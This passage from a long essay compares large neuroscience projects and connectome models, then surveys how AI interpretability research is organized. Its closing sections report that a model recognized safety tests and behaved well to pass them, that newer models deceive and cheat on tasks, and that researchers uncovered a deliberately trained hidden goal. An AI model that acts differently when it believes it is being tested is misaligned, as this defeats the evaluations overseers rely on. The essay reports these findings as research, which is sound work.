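1. Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could reach in time. The project gave up simulating the human brain cell by cell and left that to Blue Brain, according to Destexhe. Its members eventually wrote that a full replica of the brain was neither achievable nor of clear practical use. They did not replace it with another goal that outsiders could easily check.
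2. Concentrate on fewer activities. This happened slowly. In 2016 the project launched six computing platforms, for purposes such as brain simulation and robotics, which its scientific director, Katrin Amunts, described as "rather independent" at first. It narrowed its research to three areas only in the last phase, from 2020.
3. Develop models that complement each other across scales, together with the computing platforms to run and test them. The project started "co-design" projects, in which scientists and engineers specified a tool together, and it linked software for simulating single neurons with software for simulating whole brain regions. Viktor Jirsa, a member of its board, said in 2023 that the robotics group still had "zero link" to the clinical one.
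4. Bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience. The board agreed in March 2015, and the project then looked for new partners through an open call, with a scientific panel organized by the EU choosing among the applicants. This is the clearest success on the list.
5. Reserve part of the budget for open calls to outside researchers. The project did so, and Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. Carrozza and colleagues found that the flagships' calls did not always bring in the partners they most needed. Frégnac has the impression that the constantly funded groups were the ones close to the governing institutions, but nobody has measured this.
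6. Describe the project's mission clearly and faithfully. Pipa and colleagues credit a new communication strategy with correcting the public's impression of the project, though they also write that the early quarrels still partly divide the field. Frégnac objects to the later use of "digital twin" for simplified models of patients' brains, because he thinks it misleads the public in much the same way as the original promise.

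The project carried out the recommendations about who could take part much more fully than those about what to study, because a board can issue an open call by vote but cannot make several hundred scientists agree on a question that way.

### New leaders and short contracts

Destexhe joined a new 12-member panel to represent theoretical neuroscience, and he calls the reformed governance more collegial. The board of directors elected Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich, as its chair, and the scientific leadership moved from EPFL to Jülich. Marquardt, the mediator, also came from Jülich, an awkward coincidence for a project trying to move past conflicts of interest.

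By 2017 the new structure was in place, with separate science and clinical advisory boards, according to a presentation by the Human Brain Project (2017). Senior managers kept coming and going until 2020. That year EPFL lost its last central role, Forschungszentrum Jülich reported in *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020). A nonprofit association in Brussels took over as coordinator. It is named after EBRAINS, the online platform the project was building for brain data, atlases and simulation software. Paweł Świeboda, who had worked for the Commission's in-house policy center, became head of both EBRAINS and the Human Brain Project.

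The reforms also had drawbacks. Frégnac writes that the project's managers responded to the loss of trust by monitoring staff more closely, down to the animal care technicians. He also found that the project's employment contracts were on average shorter than those in ordinary research grants. Some French institutions limited researchers to two years because they feared that a longer contract would oblige them to offer a permanent job. A ten-year project should have been able to offer unusual job security, but it kept losing experienced people. FlyEM's funding also came in two-year terms, but Janelia employed the staff itself and kept some of them far longer than that.

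The two-year grants also caused trouble in the other flagship. Leaders of the graphene project complained to Carrozza and colleagues that they were constantly applying for the next round and negotiating with more than 100 partners each time. The evaluators recommended a longer funding cycle with regular checks. In the Human Brain Project, though, short grants were partly a remedy because they forced the old insiders to compete.

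### How much the project cost

Published figures for the cost disagree. Pipa and colleagues write that the project received €607 million in EU funding. The 2023 *Nature* article gives €607 million as the total, of which €406 million came from the EU. *Nature*'s version is the right one. The EU's grants, as the Human Brain Project's *HBP at the Halfway Point* (2018) lists them, add up to exactly that sum:

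| Grant | Period | EU funding |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phase | October 2013 to March 2016 | €54 million |
| First main grant | April 2016 to March 2018 | €89 million |
| Second main grant | April 2018 to March 2020 | €88 million |
| Computing infrastructure | January 2018 to December 2023 | €25 million |
| Third main grant | from April 2020 | €150 million |
| Total | | €406 million |

The third main grant was still a plan when the project made this list, but the match with *Nature*'s figure suggests that the EU paid it as intended. In a booklet footnote, the Human Brain Project (2023) describes the €607 million as "including partner contributions", so the partners contributed about €201 million.

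The original plan was for the EU and the partners to contribute about €500 million each. The EU delivered roughly four-fifths of its share, and the partners two-fifths of theirs. The mediators had warned that the EU was reducing its contribution while the scientific goals were widening, and that national agencies were reluctant to join, according to Research Professional News. The quarrel probably put some governments off. The shortfall also had an earlier cause. Carrozza and colleagues found that the Commission had not given enough thought to national priorities when it chose the flagships, although it was counting on national money.

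### Two verdicts on the result

A panel of five independent scientists wrote the 2024 assessment for the Commission, which had chosen the project, paid for most of it, and defended it in public. The official whom the panel lists as a contact, Aymard de Touzalin, was deputy head of the Commission's flagships unit in 2016, when he gave the presentation *State of Play of FET Flagships* (de Touzalin, 2016). The Commission's involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the facts the panel reports than to its adjectives, which include "transformative" and "unprecedented".

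EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* presents the assessment as "strongly positive". More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries produced over 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 spin-off companies. By the end of the project, EBRAINS held more than 1,000 datasets and had about 8,500 returning users at nearly 1,500 institutions. The project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. Pipa and colleagues do not say in their summary how it did on the other six.

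Some of the science was also useful. The Human Brain Atlas maps more than 200 areas from thin slices of donated brains and shows how the positions of these areas vary from person to person. Researchers used it to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. Jirsa's group builds a computer model of an epilepsy patient's brain from scans and uses it to estimate where the seizures start, so that surgeons know where to operate. A trial of the method recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals, and its results were still pending when the panel finished its work in July 2024. The project's engineers also opened two brain-inspired computing systems to outside users.

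Critics mostly accept this list but still find the result disappointing. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," Frégnac told *Nature*. Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist at the University of Göttingen, said he would expect a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to address, because its goal was basically "to understand the brain".

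These critics also have a history with the project. Wolf and Hansel both signed the open letter, and Wolf later left the project. Frégnac took part in the opening phase and co-wrote one of the best-known attacks on it. But statements from the project's own people support their main complaint. Jirsa conceded that there was "a lot of work to be done" in joining the parts together, and Pipa and colleagues write that linking the microscopic scale to behavior "is still in its early phase". The disagreement is mostly about what standard to judge the project by. It did well at building shared tools but did not come close to explaining the brain, though whether any simulation or map could have done so is a separate question.

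The choice of targets made the project look better than it might have otherwise. Carrozza and colleagues complained in 2017 that the flagships counted outputs that almost any research project produces, such as papers and PhD students. Counts of users and datasets are better measures for a platform, but they don't show what anyone learned from it. The Allen Institute's count of papers by outside users is more informative.

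Frégnac also points out that the project's objectives changed and that the Commission often replaced the reviewers at each phase. Nobody judged the project against one standard from beginning to end. He wants the same experts to follow a flagship throughout. He would have given the money to 10 to 20 teams, each working on a problem the scientific community agreed was hard and worth solving. His model is a group of 22 laboratories that chose to study a single decision task in mice.

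The Commission itself hesitated over funding EBRAINS. In March 2023 it rejected an application for €38 million to keep the platform running, then reopened the call in June after talks with the project. It launched EBRAINS 2.0 in January 2024 with the same sum, to last until 2026. That is about €13 million a year, compared with about €50 million a year in the project's last main grant. The platform is also on the roadmap of the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures, which Pipa and colleagues think will secure researchers' access to it. But the listing doesn't pay for computers and staff, and in 2023 the fallback was a mix of private money and support from individual countries.

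### Graphene and the BRAIN Initiative

The Graphene Flagship won the same competition as the Human Brain Project, before the same secret jury. It started in the same month and received the same EU grants in its first three phases (€54 million, €89 million and €88 million). It was at least as large, with more than 150 partners in 23 countries according to FLAG-ERA's *FET Flagship Programme* (2018), but it caused little controversy. The secrecy, the size, the funder and the two-year grants therefore cannot have been enough on their own to bring down the Human Brain Project's leaders.

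The Graphene Flagship was governed differently from the Human Brain Project. All the leaders of its subprojects sat on its executive board, so no group could have expelled another without facing that group's leader there. Chalmers University in Sweden coordinated the network loosely. The two projects also had different tasks. Graphene's members wanted to find commercial uses for a material that scientists already knew how to make and study, so they could disagree about priorities while agreeing on the project's purpose.

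Graphene's results also look better. Its final report claims that it delivered 60 to 70 percent of the specific applications it had promised, and 17 spin-off companies have raised more than €130 million from private investors. Frégnac cites a study that projects a contribution of €3.8 billion to the EU's economy by 2030. The flagship commissioned that study, so it deserves the same caution as the Commission's assessment of the Human Brain Project. Frégnac doubts that the brain project earned a similar return, but nobody has published a comparable study of it.

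The BRAIN Initiative in the United States is a better comparison for the science. President Barack Obama announced it in April 2013, less than three months after Markram's victory, and many American neuroscientists objected, as the Europeans had, that the plan was poorly conceived and would take money from other research. The National Institute of Mental Health, one of the agencies in charge, put it on hold and appointed 15 leading brain researchers, who spent a year working out a program in public workshops. They chose to develop better tools for recording, measuring and stimulating brain activity, and to have many separate teams compete for the grants.

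The Europeans had also consulted scientists. The Commission held an open consultation in 2010 and paid the six finalists to involve their research communities. But each group of applicants ran its own consultation and had a strong incentive to find support for its plan. The Americans consulted skeptics after the announcement, when funding was already likely, and let them change the plan. The year's delay was short compared with the time the Human Brain Project lost to its early conflict, which Carrozza and colleagues concluded had certainly slowed the project down.

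The BRAIN Initiative also avoided the hardest part of the problem, because it never tried to make hundreds of laboratories build one thing. Scientific American described it as distributed research under a central funding umbrella. Peer review kept applicants from awarding money to themselves, though it tends to favor established ideas. The program was due to run until 2026, and it later helped pay for proofreading the MICrONS map. A funder that gives many small grants could take over a large project's unfinished work, which the Human Brain Project's designers never planned for.

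Both of the calmer projects differed from the Human Brain Project in more than one way. But in both, the researchers helped decide what to study, and no scientist's own laboratory depended on his control of the whole budget. Concentrated power is therefore the best explanation for the revolt of 2014. It does not explain why the results stayed fragmented for eight years after the reforms. The lack of a shared, checkable goal is the more likely cause of that.

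The Commission changed its method for the next flagship, on quantum technologies, by seeking the support of scientists, companies and national governments before it settled on the plan.

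## Did the finished maps explain how brains work?

The Human Brain Project gave up its full simulation, so it never tested whether a complete description of a brain would explain how it works. The roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system was mapped in 1986, is a better test because it has so few neurons that one person could know them all by name.

### Forty years with the worm

The worm's wiring diagram appeared under the running head "The Mind of a Worm". The mappers never got the synthesis of genes, wiring and behavior that they wanted, but Jain and Lichtman credit their plan with landmark discoveries about the lineage of the worm's nerve cells and the molecules behind natural cell death.

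The diagram helped biologists design and interpret experiments, as Gomez-Marin (2021) accepts in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, though he thinks they learned "virtually nothing" about the worm's behavior from it. That is probably too harsh. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) describe an analysis that treated the worm's wiring as a simple linear system and "rediscovered" several known circuits. The wiring therefore contains information about function, although biologists had already found those circuits through experiments.

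The diagram falls short partly because some of the worm's neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that act well away from any synapse. When experimenters measured how activity spreads through living worms, the wiring alone predicted the spread poorly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, cite this result as a warning about their own model of the fly. Kyllmann and Keesey also point out that biologists still have only a handful of worm connectomes, so they know little about how the wiring varies with age, sex or experience.

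None of these problems comes from the size of the nervous system, so they would also affect a map of a larger brain.

### A model of the fly's motion vision

Modelers can now turn a wiring diagram into a working simulation and compare it with the living animal. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) with flyvis, the model that *FlyHack* later stress-tested. They combined several partial reconstructions into one diagram of the 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways, then repeated it across 721 columns to produce a model with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

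The diagram showed which neurons connect and by how many synapses. It did not show how fast each neuron reacts, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. The team assumed that these properties depend only on cell type, which left 734 unknown numbers to estimate. Without the diagram, they would have had to estimate well over a million.

They found the 734 numbers by training the model to detect motion in video clips. They trained it without recordings of neural activity, so they could use such recordings to test the result. They trained 50 copies, concentrated on the ten that did the task best, and compared the simulated cells' responses with findings from 26 earlier studies.

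Some visual neurons respond to brightening and others to darkening. Biologists had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cells that detect the direction of motion.

The model needed both detailed wiring data and training to predict neural activity well. When the team kept the full wiring but set the unknown numbers at random, the model still got most light and dark preferences right but predicted direction preferences poorly. Trained models also predicted activity poorly when they were given only which cell types connect, without the detailed pattern of connections between individual cells.

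Even with both, the trained copies disagreed. One subtype of T4 responds to upward motion in real flies. In some copies it preferred upward motion, in some downward, and in some neither. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group was only slightly better than the others. In the group that preferred downward motion, two of T4's input cells had swapped their preferences for light and dark. An experimenter could have identified the correct group by recording from any one of these cells. This result is useful because it narrows a vast number of possible mechanisms to a few that one experiment can distinguish.

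The team also tested when this approach should work, using artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They hid the strengths of one network's connections, trained a second network with the same wiring on the same task, and compared the two networks' activity. The approach worked better when connections were sparse, as they are in brains. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 percent did. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density.

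### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues modeled the whole fly brain and did not train it at all. They took 127,400 neurons from FlyWire's map and gave each one the same simple behavior. Its voltage starts at −52 millivolts, shifts when neurons connected to it fire, and leaks back toward the starting value. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The effect of one neuron on another is

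weight = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The number of synapses comes from the map. The sign depends on whether the neuron excites or inhibits its partners, which the team inferred from software predictions of the chemical each neuron releases. The other electrical properties came from earlier recordings and models. The team adjusted only one number, the 0.275.

In the model, every neuron is silent until the researchers activate some. They switched on the neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only 1 simulation out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

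The team then tested the model's predictions in living flies. In one screen, they used light to activate 106 cell types, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right 95 percent of the time, but always answering "no" would have scored 87 percent, because most cell types have no effect on the proboscis. The team reports that 91 percent of all 164 predictions it could test were right. Without the screen, the figure is 84 percent, which is a fairer measure.

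The most impressive prediction concerned a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which biologists had thought attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding but could not stop the response to strong sugar. Experiments with weak and strong sugar solutions confirmed both results.

The model's neurons start out silent, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress. The model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by suppressing another inhibitory neuron. It also missed the effect of Usnea, which probably signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that can act far from the synapse. Disabling a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

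The team chose feeding and grooming because earlier experiments had identified the sensory neurons that start these behaviors and the neurons that produce the movement. In both cases the path between them is short. The model has not had a comparable test on memory or on choices between several actions, where the state of the brain matters more.

### How a fish ignores its own signals

The elephantnose fish lives in muddy African rivers and finds prey by emitting electric pulses. The pulses interfere with its electric sense, so a brain region called the electrosensory lobe learns to predict the interference and cancel it. In an interview for *Scientists study how the brain of a fish filters out signals* (Huang, 2026), Nathaniel Sawtell of Columbia University called this a "very crisp and beautiful prediction process".

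Biologists knew that some connections in this circuit change quickly as the fish learns and others change slowly, but not why it needs both. Sawtell's group and its collaborators mapped the circuit with electron microscopes and published the results in *Nature* in September 2026. They found that the circuit always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones. Salomon Muller, a lead author, offers an explanation in *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. The fast cells learn quickly but also react to random noise, while the slow cells provide stability and cancel constant interference.

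Januszewski and Jain, whose group at Google helped make the map, call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. The map showed the pairing, but researchers had to measure the speeds in living cells, because a map of one moment cannot show how fast a connection changes. Columbia's account describes no experiment that separated the pairs to see whether the fish then learned less well. Muller's explanation is plausible, but researchers have tested it less severely than the fly predictions.

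### Reading function from wiring

Researchers have also predicted function by studying wiring, without simulating a brain. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) examined the fly's optic lobe and predicted that six cell types help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of what is in view. Kyllmann and Keesey report that later recordings confirmed this for three of the six.

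Their review also describes two kinds of neuron that inhibit each other's visual pathways. The wiring suggested that they work like a switch and that a fly's aggressive state can flip it, and experiments confirmed that aggressive behavior depends on the switch. Another team noticed eight neurons that connect to the fly's escape pathway. Activating them with light made the escape neurons easier to excite.

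These are good results, but reviews mostly report successes, and nobody knows how many predictions from wiring have failed. Shiu and colleagues' tally is more useful here because it includes the failures.

The successful predictions mostly started from some knowledge of what the circuit does. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model on motion because decades of research had shown that the cells they modeled detect it. Seung could recognize orientation detectors because neuroscientists had already studied them in other animals.

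Without that knowledge, one map can support very different conclusions about how a brain works. Analyses of the fly's network have found a short path between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals can travel easily through the whole brain. Pospisil and colleagues applied a simple model of activity to the fly's wiring and found instead that small groups of neurons work largely independently. They say researchers will have to stimulate neurons and observe the effects to find out how far signals spread. They call the resulting map of how strongly each neuron influences the others an "effectome".

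### The case against more maps

In a 2017 article, Frégnac extended his criticism of the Human Brain Project to big data in neuroscience. Fairhall drew on the article to argue that neuroscience has no overarching theory for one experiment to settle, and added that neuroscientists do not agree on which dataset would transform the field. In this view, more data will not help much until someone has better ideas about what to look for.

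Gomez-Marin objects to how neuroscientists describe their maps. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A connectome describes one level of the nervous system, the connections between cells.
2. An explanation of behavior has to relate several levels, from connections to neural activity to what the animal does.
3. These levels do not match one to one. The same circuit can do different things, and different circuits can do the same thing.
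4. The outcome also depends on things that are missing from the map, including chemical signals, the animal's body, its surroundings and its past.
5. A more detailed map therefore cannot supply the missing explanation, and scientists who offer it as one have mistaken description for explanation.

He compares the work to a journey from Boston to Lisbon. Someone could photograph every inch of the route without learning whether the traveler was going to a wedding or a funeral.

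Few connectome researchers would dispute the first four points. Lappalainen and colleagues themselves write that neither a circuit's wiring nor its task alone can determine how the circuit works. Gomez-Marin complains that his colleagues admit such things when asked and then plan their research as if these points were false.

The fifth point is right about a map on its own. But his essay predates the fly models of 2024, which predicted the behavior of untested cells from a map and a little extra information. Those models do more than describe, though they fall well short of explaining how a fly's brain works.

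His argument about priorities has held up better. Money and talented people are limited, so a giant map takes both away from other research. Theorists also have to decide which details to ignore, just as meteorologists do not track every droplet in a cloud. The fly results do not show how much detail is enough.

### Could neuroscientists understand a computer chip?

Critics of data collection often cite an experiment on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Jonas and Kording (2017) chose it for *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* because engineers understand it completely. The Visual6502 group had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches), using software and human labelers much as connectome teams do. The resulting simulation could run old video games.

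Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviors of an animal, and applied standard neuroscience analyses to the simulated chip. They hoped to recover the account that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as addition, and stores the result.

| Analysis | What it found | What engineers know |
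|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several distinct "types" | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some | No transistor is specialized for a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The tuned examples do not directly control it |
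| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products |
| Infer which regions influence each other | Some real links, with others missing | The missing links exist |
| Reduce all activity to a few signals | The chip's clock and its memory signal | Both are real but reveal little about how it computes |

The researchers had a perfect wiring diagram and the state of every transistor at every moment, so a shortage of data was not the problem. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a parable. A neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and correctly finds that those with display problems all have a broken video card, but she still does not know how a computer works.

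Jonas and Kording acknowledge several limits. They simulated only the start of each game, which left out much of what the chip can do. Removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one simple operation. They also note that a brain differs from a chip in many ways and that newer methods might do better.

They also write that connectomics is useful, since they could not have simulated the chip without its wiring diagram. They suggest that someone who understood binary arithmetic well might find the circuit that adds numbers. Seung did something similar when he looked for orientation detectors in the fly. The chip experiment is therefore stronger evidence that neuroscientists lack theories, as Frégnac argues, than that they should stop making maps.

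### What the supporters say

Jain and Lichtman respond to the critics by proposing a different standard, under which scientists understand a circuit if they can simulate its activity, predict what happens when they silence neurons or cut connections, and generate artificial connectomes that look like real ones. By the second measure, researchers already partly understand how a fly decides to extend its proboscis.

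The great advantage of this standard is that people can check it. But a model that predicts well can be as hard to understand as the brain it imitates. Jain and Lichtman expect AI to do much of the work, while Gomez-Marin worries about leaving interpretation to machines. A reliable prediction might be enough for a doctor who needs to know which cells to silence, but a scientist looking for general principles would want more.

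The more modest defense is that a map saves labor and suggests experiments. In 2020 a group of prominent neuroscientists proposed mapping a whole mouse brain, and wrote that large projects matter because "they enable investigation of continuously arising new questions". This has been true of the fly. Mapping one optic lobe revealed about 350 cell types that nobody had described. Researchers discovered another neuron type, LT52, in a connectome, then used the map to find fly strains in which they could study it and to work out what it might do. Others check their experimental results against the maps. Without the maps, every laboratory would have to trace its own neurons.

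Gomez-Marin accepts that a map can be useful in this way, but thinks its supporters should then stop promising to explain the mind. That seems fair. A map that serves as shared equipment still has to be worth its cost, and a mouse map would be enormously expensive.

### Should anyone map a whole mouse brain?

Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, puts a mouse's brain at about 6,500 times the size of a fly's. Payne works at E11 Bio, a nonprofit developing a cheaper way to make connectomes, and adapted these estimates for electron microscopy from a report by Wellcome, the British research funder:

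| Step | Yearly figures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million spread over 5 years | $0.3 billion |
| Alignment and segmentation | $400 million a year for 2 years | $0.8 billion |
| Proofreading | $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years | $7 to $21 billion as stated, but $14 to $30 billion when multiplied out |

The proofreading figures do not agree, and Payne does not explain the difference. FlyWire's fly brain took 33.1 person-years to proofread, and 6,500 times that is about 215,000 person-years. At $100,000 a person-year, this comes to $21.5 billion, just above the stated range and in the middle of the multiplied one. This rough check assumes that the work grows in proportion to volume and cannot settle which range is right, but it suggests that $7 billion is optimistic without much better software.

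Payne also says that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost, but on these figures its share is between 86 and 96 percent, depending on the total. Even the lowest estimate for the whole project is more than ten times what the Human Brain Project spent.

Storage is another difficulty. Kyllmann and Keesey cite an estimate of an exabyte for one mouse brain, about as much as a million laptops hold. Payne estimates that storing the raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion and expects that software will have to compress them as they arrive. Compression might make it harder for later researchers to check a doubtful connection against the original images.

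E11 Bio's alternative, PRISM, gives each neuron a random combination of proteins that serves as a barcode. Technicians expand the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can read the barcodes, and software uses them to match pieces of the same cell that people would otherwise have to join. Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. A mouse has at least 70 million neurons, so the method needs many more combinations, which Payne plans to add. In December 2024 he predicted a hundredfold cut in cost and a whole mouse connectome within five years. The forecast deserves some caution because he was also looking for partners and his evidence was a pilot study of part of the hippocampus.

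The best argument for mapping a mouse brain is that its structures are much more like ours than a fly's are. Supporters also hope to compare healthy and diseased brains, but that would require many maps, so the price would have to fall a great deal.

Fairhall co-wrote the 2020 proposal. A year later, she still expected the map to help constrain models of the brain, but warned that models based on wiring might be severely limited without information about ion channels, gap junctions and chemical modulation. The worm's history supports her warning, as do the fly models' mistakes, several of which came from leaving out this information.

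The money could also go to mapping more animals of similar complexity, which Kyllmann and Keesey distinguish from mapping more complex brains. At the 44 person-years it took to proofread the male fly, $7 billion would pay for proofreading about 1,600 more flies. A few dozen flies of different ages and experiences would be enough to show how much wiring varies, which one mouse could not.

Mapping a larval zebrafish is a cheaper way than mapping a mouse to find out whether the fly results extend to vertebrates. For Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, researchers there and at Harvard and Google recorded a young zebrafish's brain activity while it behaved, then mapped the same brain's wiring. Google has released a preliminary version of the data. Modelers can now use the wiring to predict the activity and check their predictions against recordings from the same fish. If the predictions fail even with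 the missing information added, spending billions on a mouse would be hard to justify.

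## How is interpretability research organized now?

Neuroscientists who want a mouse connectome can point to several finished fly maps, each with a published count of the labor it took and the connections it missed. Interpretability researchers have no comparable map of a neural network. In late 2026 they work in teams inside the leading AI companies, at the startup Goodfire, and in nonprofits and universities. Each employer sets its own goals, and two of the most important employers have changed theirs since December 2025.

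### Who does the work

Interpretability research is scattered across AI companies, independent research groups and universities. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organization Apollo Research, small groups such as EleutherAI, FAR AI and Decode Research, and universities including MIT, Harvard and King's College London. OpenAI also has an interpretability team, which trained small sparse models with a readable circuit for closing quotation marks.

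Author lists also give a rough idea of team sizes. One of Anthropic's main interpretability papers of 2026 has 20 authors, all from the company. Google DeepMind's new strategy has eight authors, and Goodfire's largest study of neurons has five. These numbers are closer to FlyEM's 22 dedicated staff in 2019 than to the hemibrain paper's 108 authors.

People often move between the groups. Bilal Chughtai was at Apollo Research when he co-wrote the survey, and by December of that year he had co-written Google DeepMind's strategy. Newcomers do a good deal of the research through mentoring programs such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Google DeepMind's examples of good practice include three MATS projects that its staff supervised.

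A researcher's employer largely determines which models they can open up:

| Group | Models it has recently studied |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own Claude models, including some before release |
| Google DeepMind | Its own Gemini models, including transcripts from their training |
| OpenAI | Small sparse models that it trained for the purpose |
| Goodfire | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba |
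| Anthropic Fellows | Mostly open-weight models |

Anyone can examine open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. Company staff can also examine unreleased models, which is a large advantage. Google DeepMind's team attributes part of the success of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic to being among the first to examine each new model, with access to private training data.

Goodfire sells interpretability as a product. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company says it wants to find problems inside models, trace them to their causes and fix them with "surgical edits". According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.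 Under an arrangement from November 2026, Goodfire is to place researchers inside OpenAI.

Shared public tools partly make up for the difference in access. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on shared computers so that researchers without the hardware can inspect and change activations remotely. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look through the internals of open-weight models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved "lens", a method for reading out which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation, in *Circuits Updates*. They released the code and the fitted lenses, and put a demonstration on Neuronpedia.

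Interpretability groups share software, which is a healthy habit, but they apply it to different models and describe those models in different units. Their findings therefore don't combine into a single description, whereas FlyWire pooled results in a shared copy of the brain.

### Sparse autoencoders

After 2023, much of the field's effort went into one tool, and its record explains a good deal of what the companies did next. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It learns a long list of directions, each a candidate feature, and approximates each activation h by a weighted sum of a few of them, written ĥ. Training looks for the directions, and for their strengths f₁ to fₘ (each zero or positive), that make this total as small as possible:

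|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The λ term penalizes every feature in use, so most strengths end up at zero. People or programs then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature.

Researchers judged an autoencoder mainly by its reconstruction error and how many features were active, so a lower error at the same number of active features counted as progress. Nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features could be trusted.

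In 2024, Bushnaq suggested a more informative scale in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running series of forum notes. Researchers would replace a model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, measure how much worse the model predicts the next word, and estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that bad from scratch. Bushnaq estimated that adding one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually left the model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computation. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

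Most papers made the damage look small because they reported the loss (the model's prediction error) on a linear scale. Each further reduction in loss takes far more computation than the last, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq extrapolated from published curves, and Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team, replied that the right curve for a given model is usually hard to find. Bushnaq's estimate is therefore rough, but even the milder version is a lot of damage for a tool meant to show what the model computes.

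Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, and describes what it learned in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In its first six months on the method, the team found that autoencoders still worked on the largest models and designed versions with lower error. It did not find out whether they were any use. It learned more when it gave them jobs to do:

- **Classifying text.** The team trained classifiers that could look at only a few autoencoder features. Because such a classifier is easier to interpret, the team predicted that it would hold up better on text unlike its training examples. By and large it did not.
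- **Unlearning.** Attempts to remove chosen knowledge from a model with autoencoders did similarly poorly.
- **Steering.** When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, autoencoders did not beat a much simpler method.

In the steering case, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior and measured a rate of 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction for "this is a test" by taking the difference in the model's activations between two contrasting prompts. When they repeated the tests with that direction subtracted from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. Google DeepMind's team points out how little work this took compared with the effort that had gone into finding cleaner directions with autoencoders.

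The experiment established that the 0 percent was wrong, but the 8 percent does not measure how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the bad behavior, and subtracting a direction can have side effects.

Autoencoders did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to find features in language models for whether the model knows facts about a person or thing, and to help uncover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. Google DeepMind's team therefore still calls them powerful for exploration, but it cut back its work on them because they did not seem useful enough to justify the resources the field was putting into them. Other researchers kept working on them, and a June 2026 project write-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described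 them as a valuable tool.

### Google DeepMind changes course

On December 1, 2025, the team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now chooses problems it thinks matter for making very capable AI safe, and judges its methods by whether they solve those problems.

Disappointment was only part of the reason. The newest models had begun to deceive, cheat on tasks and behave differently when tested, so researchers could study these problems directly instead of preparing for them. The older methods were also poorly suited to these models, which reason at length, use tools and do much of their work across thousands of generated words. And because networks partly compensate when a researcher removes a component, experiments on single components are hard to interpret.

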